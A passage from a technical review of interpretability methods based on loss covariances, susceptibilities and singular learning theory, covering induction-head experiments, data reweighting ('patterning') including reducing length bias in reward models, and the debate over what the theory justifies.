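*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance, without the minus sign, to map which inputs a network treats alike. The inputs needn't come from the training data. In theory, if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the localized posterior splits into independent distributions, one for each set, so the losses on the two tasks have zero covariance.

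They tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, using 10,000 problems split evenly between the tasks. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A plot of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. In a related analysis, they reduced the average changes in loss to a single principal component. That component separated the tasks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.931, so it would put a random pair of problems, one from each task, in the right order 93.1% of the time.

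However, each task had its own vocabulary, so the weights that represent the tokens were separate from the start. This could reduce the covariance between tasks even if the rest of the network handled both tasks together. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model uses separate mechanisms. A harder test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and a single extra token to indicate the operation.

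They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy in which, for example, a terrier is a dog and a dog is a mammal. For each of 10,000 images, they found the 30 images with other labels that correlated most strongly with it. These shared a WordNet category with the original image more often than expected by chance, especially when the original had a specific label. The agreement was strongest for categories in the middle of the hierarchy. A plot of all the images separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between.

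The strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, γ, affected which images were neighbours. With γ = 100, neighbours tended to have similar colours, and with γ = 1,300 they tended to belong to similar categories. The network may well use both kinds of information. A token group that disappears when γ changes could therefore reflect a real similarity that is visible only at one scale of disturbance.

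### What a high covariance can mean

Two tokens may have a high covariance because the model predicts them by the same mechanism, but there are at least two other explanations.

Two tokens' losses may covary simply because they are the same token. The last layer of a language model has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which determine that token's score. Random changes to these weights that raise the score for "the" lower the loss wherever "the" is correct, whatever mechanism predicts it. Adam and colleagues found the equivalent problem with image labels. After ten sampling steps on an untrained network, they could recover every image's label from the correlations, although the network had learned nothing. They therefore prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbours.

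Removing identical tokens may not be enough, because if the model gives some probability to a third token in both contexts, raising that token's score increases both losses. For example, the losses on images of two different dog breeds could be correlated because the network gives some probability to a third breed for both. This might explain part of the agreement with WordNet. Researchers could check by keeping the last layer fixed during sampling. Most of Kreer and colleagues' language experiments already do this, since they vary only the attention weights.

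The other explanation is that both predictions are fragile, so their losses rise and fall with the overall damage to the model. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images the wrong labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. The losses on these images had an average variance of 2.138, compared with 1.112 for the others, and the images formed their own cluster. They may have clustered because the network uses a shared mechanism for memorised exceptions, or only because its predictions on them are all fragile.

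Dividing the covariance by the two losses' standard deviations gives a correlation, which removes the effect of differences in how much each loss varies. This can change the ranking, as in the following invented example. The first four rows give each loss relative to its own average.

| | Query | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | −0.3 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
| Draw 2 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.6 |
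| Draw 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.6 |
| Draw 4 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Covariance with query | | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Correlation with query | | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Token B has 12 times the covariance, but token A has the higher correlation. The covariance better predicts which token would change the query's loss more if it had more weight in training. For grouping tokens, the correlation is probably better, because otherwise the most volatile tokens would dominate. But the correlation also counts tokens whose losses barely move as much as any others, and for those tokens it may mostly measure sampling noise.

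A correlation doesn't remove the effect of general damage either. If the overall size of the disturbance contributes 0.04 to the variance of each of two losses, and unrelated changes contribute 0.01, the losses have a correlation of 0.8 even if they share no mechanism. One possible remedy is to subtract the part of each token's loss that the average loss predicts and correlate what remains.

### Influence that changes during training

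Lee and colleagues argue that influence should change size, and sometimes sign, as a model learns. Suppose the posterior is evenly divided between two solutions, and the second gives each of two tokens a loss 2 nats lower than the first does. Switching between the solutions adds ½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1 to the covariance. When 90% of the probability is on one solution, the contribution falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.36, so influence should peak in the middle of the transition. If the second solution instead raises one token's loss by 2 nats, the contribution is negative.

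This argument holds only if the posterior covers both solutions, but the localized posterior stays near one of them. A peak in the measured influence may therefore have another cause, such as a change in the shape of the loss around the checkpoint.

Lee and colleagues saw the influence change sign in the two-layer linear network they used to check their covariance estimates. The network learned the features of eight living things, first distinguishing animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hurt once the network was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. When they removed the dog for just 100 of the 10,000 epochs at a time, the effect on the cat was greatest around epoch 6,000, when the estimated influence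 peaked.

The published comparison used the sampler settings that gave the highest correlation with retraining. It therefore shows that some settings can reproduce the pattern, but it overstates how well the method would do for someone who hadn't already retrained the network. The correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the agreement probably isn't a fluke. A fairer test would choose the settings using some of the eight items and measure the agreement on the others.

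For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, word endings and induction patterns. They averaged the influence between classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training but soon began to hurt each other. The influence among induction patterns strengthened from about step 128 to about step 30,000 and then weakened. As they point out, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found a similar course for the induction circuit. But their stated definition of an induction pattern includes any repeated pair of tokens, even a common one like "of the", so the early increase may come from common phrases.

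They chose the settings for these plots by how well a token's most influential neighbours predicted its class. This favours settings that make influence between tokens of the same class look strong. However, they report similar changes over training with the other settings they tried.

A more controlled experiment used sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, with no tokens in common between sequences. Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. The correlation between the repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads' attention scores began to rise, while correlations involving the unrepeated parts stayed low. Neither shared tokens nor common phrases can explain this, so it is the best evidence here that covariance can detect a shared mechanism. But the repeated tokens also became predictable at the same time, so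 they may have become sensitive to the same general damage. Varying only the induction heads' weights, and then only those of other heads, would help separate these explanations.

Lee and colleagues also trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times with the same initialization and data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four during a different 500-step window. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight starting at step 2,000 had little effect on when they formed.

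The helpful windows came when the influence among induction patterns was strengthening quickly. Each window had only one run, so the exact timing could depend on the starting weights. The influence measurements may also have been unnecessary, since the heads' attention scores might have identified the same windows with much less compute.

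## Testing susceptibilities by changing the training data

Lee and colleagues used a rule about repeated text to find the tokens in induction patterns, then gave those tokens extra weight during training. Researchers can also choose tokens by their susceptibilities. If a susceptibility measures how a component responds to the data, then reweighting the data and retraining the model should change the component in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet use the term "patterning" for starting with a desired change inside the model and working back to the data that should produce it.

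### Solving for the data weights

Suppose we give some tokens small extra weights, which we take evenly from the rest of the data. Let h be the list of extra weights, and let μ be the list of the components' measured quantities, averaged over the localized posterior. To first order, as Elliott and Murfet show, μ changes by

dμ = nβ X h,

where X is the susceptibility matrix turned on its side, with a row for each component and a column for each token. Patterning fixes dμ and solves for h.

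Here is an invented example with two tokens and two heads, taking nβ to be 1:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 2 | 2 |

We want to raise head 1's quantity by 0.01 and leave head 2's unchanged. Extra weight on token A alone would raise both. Solving 3h_A + h_B = 0.01 and 2h_A + 2h_B = 0 gives h_A = 0.005 and h_B = −0.005, so the training data should contain more of token A and less of token B.

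The answer is much larger if the heads respond almost identically. With 3 and 1.1 in the second row, h_A is about 0.037 and h_B is −0.1. This is a practical problem because the heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer respond very similarly.

A real matrix has far more tokens than components, so many sets of weights produce the same first-order change. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, X⁺, picks the set with the smallest sum of squares:

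h = X⁺ dμ / nβ.

If no weights can produce the target exactly, the answer is the weights that come closest. When the target is the list of head loadings for one principal component, the weights are proportional to the tokens' values on that component, divided by the component's strength. Weak components therefore need large changes to the data, and sampling errors in them can distort the weights badly. Elliott and Murfet advise leaving these components out or damping them.

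### Speeding up and preventing induction

Wang and Murfet tested the method on the second principal component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They computed susceptibilities for enough training text to last about 4,000 steps, then trained new models for about 20,000 steps by repeating that text.

Tokens with positive values on the component kept a weight of 1. Tokens with values below −2, which are mostly induction patterns, had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. The weight changed linearly between −2 and 0, so a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the experiment with a maximum weight of 4. This differs slightly from the formula, which would also reduce the weight of tokens with positive values.

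The researchers trained four models with each weighting. Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier in training and attended more strongly to earlier matches. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet plot the timing but don't say how many steps earlier the heads formed.

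They also compared the susceptibilities of one model from each group. The second component accounted for 2.96% of the variance with ordinary weights and 0.98% with a weight of 0. But it accounted for only 2.16% with a weight of 4, so its share of the variance isn't a reliable measure of how strong the circuit is. Removing the induction patterns had side effects, including changes in the susceptibilities of word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

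The experiment shows that the second component identifies tokens that matter for learning induction. However, the only control was training with ordinary weights, and a method that needs much less compute, such as Lee and colleagues' repetition rule, might have worked as well. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the original model.

A better control would give the same total weight to tokens chosen by the repetition rule. Another useful test would reweight only the tokens on which the two methods disagree. If reweighting tokens that have strongly negative susceptibilities but don't repeat an earlier pair also speeds up induction, then the susceptibilities contain information that a count of repetitions does not.

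### Removing and adding long runs of one character

Wang and Murfet also edited the training text by hand, without solving for weights. To stunt the spacing fin, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, or with a newline if the run ended in one. They then retrained the model and measured its susceptibilities on ordinary text. The tokens that had formed the fin were spread across another part of the plot in a less coherent order. The retrained model's loss was slightly higher than the original's on ordinary text but nearly the same on the edited text, so it was probably worse mainly at predicting runs of spaces.

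To create a new fin, the researchers replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of up to 50. The retrained model's plot had a new fin, in which the brackets were ordered by how many came before them. This is weaker evidence, because they measured these susceptibilities on the edited text, which has many more long runs of brackets to plot. The original model might have produced a similar fin on the same text.

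### Choosing between two algorithms

In the bracket-string task, a model can learn either to check the nesting or to count the brackets. To find out which it does, researchers test it on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. The training data contains no strings of this kind. The model accepts them if it counts brackets and rejects them if it checks nesting.

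When two solutions fit the data equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. Here X has one row per solution. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the pseudo-inverse weights each string by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

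They measured 1,024 strings on 30 trained models, examined the strings with the largest differences, and generated more like them. Some were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The researchers predicted that adding these would push models towards counting. Others had two brackets too many of one type, and they predicted that adding these would push models towards checking the nesting. They trained 100 new models on each dataset:

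| Training data | Average share of badly nested test strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 49.7% |

Both changes had the predicted effect. The first result is more impressive because all 100 models learned to count, whereas one might have guessed that near misses would teach a model to check the nesting more carefully.

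The learning coefficients didn't entirely behave as intended, though. The strings with almost equal counts should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and the nesting solution's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction. The changes were large. For the almost nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with a kind that makes up only about 0.5% of random strings.

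### Reducing bias in reward models

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, even when those responses are wrong. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in a reward model they had trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labeled.

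The study measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The correct response is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, the incorrect response is in the Hard comparisons, and the styles match in the Normal comparisons. The rows of X were the model's losses on these three sets of comparisons, whereas in the induction experiment they were attention heads. The study therefore tests whether covariances between losses can predict the effects of data, but not whether susceptibilities can identify mechanisms.

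The researchers aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They chose this target and the strength of the reweighting after trying several. The resulting weights had an average of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% were negative, and for these pairs the researchers swapped the labels, so a weight of −0.3 became a weight of 0.3 on the opposite preference. In a second version, they set separate targets for five kinds of question, such as mathematics and code. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs, in percent:

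| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2), but Easy accuracy fell by almost as much. The model relied less on style, but its accuracy on the Normal comparisons fell slightly, so it didn't get better at judging content. RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, measures the loss in general accuracy, but it isn't fully independent because the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets.

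The three-target version also lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on questions that sound alarming but are harmless. The researchers suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The reweighting had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27. When the researchers set the pairs' weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. The weights had therefore helped them find the pairs whose reduced weight caused most of the drop.

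The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 points in one based on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Much of what the weights measure therefore applies beyond the 9-billion-parameter model, although it may depend on the model family or training setup.

The method seems to do more than give less weight to pairs in which the better response is longer. The correlation between the weights and the difference in length is only −0.23. One model was also trained with weights based on length alone. Its Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but its Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and its RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. In the corresponding patterning run, these accuracies changed by +12.2, −13.6 and −1.5 points.

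The length-based weights were deliberately strong, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. If their effects scaled proportionally, a milder version with the same 12.2-point gain would lower the score on Easy by about 17 points and on RewardBench 2 by about 4. Patterning would still do better, but by much less. A comparison with weights from the classical influence function would be more informative, because it would show whether sampling the posterior helps.

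Other methods can also reduce the bias with less compute. SteerRM suppresses formatting features in a reward model while the model runs, and requires no training. By comparison, computing the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target requires another training run. SteerRM's best reported gain on Hard comparisons is 13.2 points, on a different reward model. A large, curated dataset can achieve much more. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 26 million curated pairs scored 86.5% on the Hard comparisons.

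### From a local derivative to a new training run

Elliott and Murfet show that the covariance formula is exact for a very small change in weight, whatever the shape of the loss. But these experiments make large changes to the data and then train a new model, so the formula doesn't guarantee their results.

For the reward model, the first-order formula predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2 nats and the Hard loss will fall by about 2 nats. Wang and colleagues note that these changes are comparable to the losses themselves, which is far too large to expect a first-order prediction to be accurate. They use the formula to choose the direction in which to change the training data, and they find a suitable strength by trial and error.

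A susceptibility also describes only models close to the trained one, but a new training run may take a different path. In the induction experiment, the formula predicts a change in how tightly the loss constrains existing heads, not when heads will form in a new model. To predict when they will form, we have to assume that the data that existing heads respond to also help such heads form. Wang and Murfet also assume that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours, which they call a hypothesis.

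The effect of the data can reverse during training, as it did when Lee and colleagues gave induction patterns extra weight at different times. A single measurement at the end of training can't predict such a reversal.

One solution is to measure susceptibilities throughout training. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did this with a 15-million-parameter transformer trained to generate 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They measured how the loss responded to small changes in the density of occupied sites, counting only the model's predictions at sites that had to be occupied to complete a path. The response was larger for sparser grids at every checkpoint they show, which they took to mean that sparse grids make paths easier to learn. When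 they retrained the model with a larger share of sparse grids, it learned to generate connected paths sooner, and with a larger share of dense grids it learned later.

This prediction depended on knowing which sites mattered. When Hitchcock and colleagues counted every site, the response mostly reflected how far the density was from the middle of the training range.

Even when such predictions succeed, tokens with similar susceptibilities may not share a mechanism, because the same change in the data could help several mechanisms at once. To test whether they do, researchers could give extra weight to half the tokens in one of the Pythia-14M clusters and see whether the model also learns the other half sooner, compared with equally frequent tokens from outside the cluster.

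## What singular learning theory does and does not justify

Wang and Murfet relied on singular learning theory when they chose bracket strings to push a model towards counting or towards checking the nesting. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory to describe Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same predictions, such as neural networks. One of its main theorems, the free-energy expansion, describes which solutions the posterior favours. Susceptibilities rest on the covariance identity, which does not depend on the theory. Neither result is about mechanisms, so it takes several more steps to conclude that the tokens in a group share one.

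### The free-energy expansion

Take a region of weight space whose lowest loss is at w\*. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior and the integral covers the region. The free energy is F = −log Z, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. For large n,

F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m come from the volume law, which makes the integral shrink roughly like n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm therefore grows roughly like λ log n. Watanabe's proof also accounts for L coming from a random sample.

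The posterior therefore trades off loss against the learning coefficient. Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.001 nats lower than solution B, but a learning coefficient 50 higher. With n = 100,000, A's lower loss counts for it by 100 nats and its higher coefficient counts against it by 576, so the posterior puts more weight on B. With n = 1,000,000, the figures are 1,000 and 691, so the posterior puts more weight on A. Here n is the amount of data the posterior is conditioned on, not the number of training steps, although the switch from B to A resembles a model moving from a simple solution to a more complex one during training.

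A low learning coefficient is different from a large region. Making B's region a million times larger would lower its free energy by only 13.8 nats, regardless of n.

Skalse (2023) notes in the LessWrong essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the expansion assumes independent samples, very large n and an analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. Networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, don't have an exactly analytic loss. In the comments on the essay, Murfet adds that it is an open question whether another condition, which limits how much the losses fluctuate, is appropriate for deep learning.

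Skalse illustrates the importance of an analytic loss with the function min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along two crossing lines. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, only about 10% of the low-loss area is in the central square where both are between −0.1 and 0.1, however low the loss threshold is. With the analytic loss x²y², the share is 42% for losses below 10⁻⁶ and 69% for losses below 10⁻¹², so the posterior concentrates where the lines cross, but slowly.

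### The covariance identity

The covariance identity has much weaker conditions. The averages have to exist, and the change in the data has to be very small. It doesn't require large n, an analytic loss or a checkpoint at a minimum of the loss.

However, the identity describes only the distribution that the covariance comes from. In Elliott and Murfet's simulated magnet, for example, the simulation gets stuck at low temperatures with nearly all the spins pointing up or nearly all down, and the measured covariances become small. The true distribution includes both arrangements and has large covariances. Elliott and Murfet compare the stuck simulation to the localized posterior, which covers a single basin of the loss.

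### Does training sample from the posterior?

Language model training follows noisy gradients from one starting point for a chosen number of steps, rather than sampling from a posterior. To use the free-energy expansion to predict what a model will learn, we have to assume that training favours roughly the same solutions as the posterior.

Skalse doesn't count this among his objections. He argues that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves roughly like random sampling from all the weight settings that fit the training data. One commenter disagrees, saying that networks sometimes memorise modular addition when a more general solution is available. Skalse replies that the posterior also gives the memorising solution some probability, and asks whether networks memorise more often than that probability implies.

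Comparing how often training reaches each solution with the posterior odds would be a good test of whether training samples from the posterior. If the general solution's free energy is 10 nats lower than the memorising solution's, it is about 22,000 times as probable under the posterior. If one training run in twenty still ended in memorisation, training could not be sampling from that posterior.

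There is some theoretical support for a connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker) models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, with reasonable settings, the local steady state of SGD is effectively a posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for how accessible each region is. This result applies only if SGD reaches a steady state, and it covers plain SGD, whereas language models are usually trained with adaptive optimizers.

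Grouping tokens doesn't depend on this connection. Sampling from the localized posterior disturbs an existing model, and the resulting covariances can be informative however training found the weights. This is the best argument for using learning coefficients and susceptibilities as measurements, but it doesn't justify predictions about which solution a new training run will find.

### The dispute over generalisation

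Skalse's main complaint is that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on data they haven't seen. Enthusiasts had suggested that the posterior favours low learning coefficients, that low coefficients mean simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse attacks the middle step with a model that has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

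The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, even though the constant function is simpler.

The example doesn't quite work. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five terms, and the learning coefficient is 1/2 at every solution. With enough different inputs to tell the two functions apart, the coefficient is 5/2 for both, since each of the five terms contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, and only the multiplicities differ.

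But the two-weight model f(x) = ax⁴ + b³ does illustrate his point. With enough different inputs, the learning coefficient is 1 at the constant function 1 and 2/3 at x⁴. It is lower at x⁴ because b is zero there, so a small change in b adds an error proportional to b⁶, which contributes only 1/6 to the coefficient. The learning coefficient depends on how the weights represent the function, so a low value doesn't have to mean that the function is simple.

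Murfet accepts this general point. He distinguishes the learning coefficient, which measures complexity relative to a particular model, from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many weights can generalise at all, but says it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse replies that this is exactly his criticism. Murfet also grants that some popular accounts of the theory could mislead readers, and says the theory's value currently lies in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

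Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputes Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the prior and the way weights map to functions. He points out that the learning coefficient λ depends on both, as well as on the data. He also cites Watanabe's result that the expected error of Bayesian prediction approaches λ/n. With λ = 1,000 and n = 100,000, that is 0.01 nats. This result is about generalisation, but it requires a model that can represent the true distribution, and it doesn't explain why λ should be small for neural networks trained on ordinary data.

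Another commenter argues that polynomials are a poor guide to neural networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can change without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden bends, and so leave the weights more freedom. Skalse agrees that this is probably true of neural networks, but says it is an additional fact that doesn't follow from the theorems.

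They also disagree about how much data the theory needs. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the approximation's error can be very large in models with many weights, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a critic guesses that networks usually generalise correctly with less data than the expansion needs to be accurate. A defender replies that approximations of this kind often work well with moderate amounts of data, and that experiments are needed to settle the question. Neither side offers a measurement on a language model in that thread.

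### Learning coefficients at finite temperature

The same problem affects estimates from a checkpoint, because researchers have to choose a finite nβ. Suppose a model has one weight, with an excess loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w². The curvature at zero is positive, so the true learning coefficient is 1/2. But with nβ = 10,000 and no pull towards the checkpoint, a perfect sampler would give 0.25, as if the second term weren't there. The estimate would get close to 1/2 only with nβ far above 100 million.

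The 0.25 estimate is arguably more useful because it describes the loss at the scale that matters for this amount of data, but it depends on that scale, so the theorems about λ don't automatically apply to it. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model seems to have this problem throughout, since its estimates kept growing with nβ and never reached a plateau.

Susceptibilities depend on the learning coefficient estimates not having reached their limit. Ji and colleagues show that when loss is measured as the divergence from a fixed set of predictions, changing how common each input is doesn't change the true learning coefficient, as long as no input's share changes by more than a bounded factor. For example, suppose a head has one weight, u, and affects only one kind of text, on which its excess loss is u². If this text makes up a fraction p of the data, the average excess loss is pu², and the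 learning coefficient is 1/2 for any p above zero. But with nβ = 100 and γ = 100, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.32 as p goes from 50% to 90%. A susceptibility measures this kind of change. In this setting, the susceptibility of the true learning coefficient would be zero for every input.

### From geometry to a computation

Ji and colleagues give the most precise account of what a component's learning coefficient can reveal. For a displacement u of the component's weights, they list the resulting changes in the model's log-odds for every possible next token at every position being tested. Call this list G(u). Its Jacobian is the table of how fast each entry changes as each weight moves, and the rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the predictions. If the rank is the same number r at every point near the trained weights,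 then

λ = r/2.

The learning coefficient is thus half the number of independent constraints that the predictions place on the component. In the proof, the divergence between the old and new predictions near the checkpoint lies between two fixed multiples of |G(u)|². When the rank is constant, we can choose coordinates so that G depends on exactly r of them. The divergence then behaves like a sum of r squares, each of which contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The proposition assumes a finite set of test inputs, analytic predictions and no next token with a probability of exactly zero.

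The constant-rank condition is restrictive, especially for single components, which can violate it even when the whole model satisfies it. In another of their examples, two weights x and y change the output by y + x². When both weights vary, the rank is 1 everywhere and the learning coefficient is 1/2. If we hold y at zero and vary only x, the rank is 0 at the trained value and 1 on either side of it. The excess loss is then x⁴, so the learning coefficient is 1/4.

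When the proposition does apply, it gives the number of constraints but not their importance. Ji and colleagues show this with a normally distributed output with mean sθ and variance 1, where the trained value of θ is 1. The divergence is s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s, but removing the weight by setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats. The table also gives the estimate that a perfect sampler would produce with nβ = 100 and γ = 10.

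| s | True learning coefficient | Estimate | Effect of removing the weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 |

The estimated learning coefficient tracks the effect of removal when s is small, but not once the weight is well constrained. So when the estimate ranks components in roughly the same order as ablation does, this may be partly because it is far from the true coefficient.

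Two models can also give identical outputs on every input but compute them differently. One model might multiply its input by a single weight c = 4, and another might multiply it by a and then by b, where a = b = 2. Only the second has an intermediate value that a researcher could patch. The true learning coefficient is 1/2 in both. For inputs of size 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 in the first model and 8 in the second, so with nβ = γ = 100 the estimates of the learning coefficient are 0.25 and 0.44. But different estimates don't prove that the algorithms differ, because rescaling the single weight in the first model could also give it a curvature of 8.

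Weight disturbances can distinguish two implementations if the implementations respond differently to the internal changes that the disturbances produce. Ji and colleagues show that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect as patching in the output that the component would have with the new weights. A weight disturbance is therefore a kind of activation intervention, but a limited one, because a single weight change has to produce the activation changes on all inputs.

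Small disturbances may miss differences that ablation reveals. Two models could respond identically when a head's output changes by 10%, even if in one of them another head takes over when the output falls by more than half. Sampling near the checkpoint would give the same results for both, but ablating the head would damage only the model without a backup.

### From similar responses to a shared mechanism

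Even an exact susceptibility compresses a lot of information. Suppose the checkpoint is a minimum for a component's weights and the losses are parabolas nearby. If the covariance comes from the component's own draws, a direct calculation gives

χ = −½ Σ μᵢcᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)².

The sum runs over the directions in which the component's weights can move, chosen so that the average loss has no second-order cross terms between them. Along direction i, the average loss has curvature μᵢ and the token's loss has curvature μᵢ + cᵢ.

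Susceptibility is a single number for each component, so different values of cᵢ can give the same susceptibility. Suppose a head has two directions with equal μ, one that matters for closing brackets and one that matters for repeating names. If the bracket token has c = (1, 0) and the name token has c = (0, 1), their susceptibilities for this head are identical. Predictions of tokens with similar rows in the susceptibility matrix may therefore depend on the same components to a similar degree, but for different computations.

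The opposite can also happen, as Elliott and Murfet's second magnet experiment shows. They divided a grid into a left region, an upper right region and a lower right region. A wall separates the two right regions, but both are open to the left. They measured how strongly each of six spins covaried with the total spin of each region. Every spin covaried most strongly with its own region, with covariances of about 25 to 41. But the upper spin on the left had covariances of 15 with the upper right region and 3 with the lower right, while the lower spin on the left had covariances of 4 and 13. Because of this difference, a clustering algorithm could easily split the left region in two, although no wall divides it.

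### Is curvature enough?

The formula for χ uses linear response and curvature, but nothing from singular learning theory. The theory would matter if the loss were far from a parabola where the sampler explores. Ji and colleagues found that the loss of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was almost exactly a parabola wherever the model kept its predictions. However, they didn't test susceptibilities, and the losses on individual tokens could be further from a parabola.

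In the formula, for a given cᵢ, a direction contributes most when its curvature is γ/nβ. That curvature is 100 with the settings Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M, and directions with curvatures of 1 or 10,000 contribute about 1/25 as much. Directions with zero curvature contribute nothing, although they are where singular learning theory differs most from a calculation based on curvature. If the formula is a good approximation for that model, the 510 clusters mostly reflect directions with moderate curvature.

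Sampling could still be the most practical way to compute susceptibilities, because it requires only the losses, while the formula requires the curvature of every token's loss along every direction. Researchers could check the formula on a few thousand tokens and one or two heads. If it reproduced the sampled values, the case for the token groups wouldn't depend on singular learning theory. If it didn't, they would need to check whether the sampler had reached weights where the model makes different predictions.

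## Mechanisms that these signals miss

Loss curves and susceptibilities both come from changes in the loss on a sample of tokens. They can miss a mechanism if the loss barely changes when the mechanism forms or when the sampler disturbs it, or if the sample contains no tokens whose loss depends on it.

### Redundant components

Suppose two heads can each produce the right output alone. A simple model of this is

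f(a, b) = a + b − ab,

where a and b are the strengths of the two heads. In the trained model both are 1, so f is 1. Removing either head sets its strength to 0 and leaves f at 1, but removing both makes f fall to 0.

Small disturbances are as misleading as single ablations. If a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, then f = 1 − uv. If the loss is half the squared error, the excess loss is u²v²/2, which is zero whenever only one head varies. Each head alone therefore has a learning coefficient of 0 and zero susceptibility to every token. Letting both heads vary helps only a little. If their typical displacement is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.00005 on average, whereas removing both heads raises it by 0.5. A loss curve would show the first head forming but not the second, because the output is already correct when the second forms.

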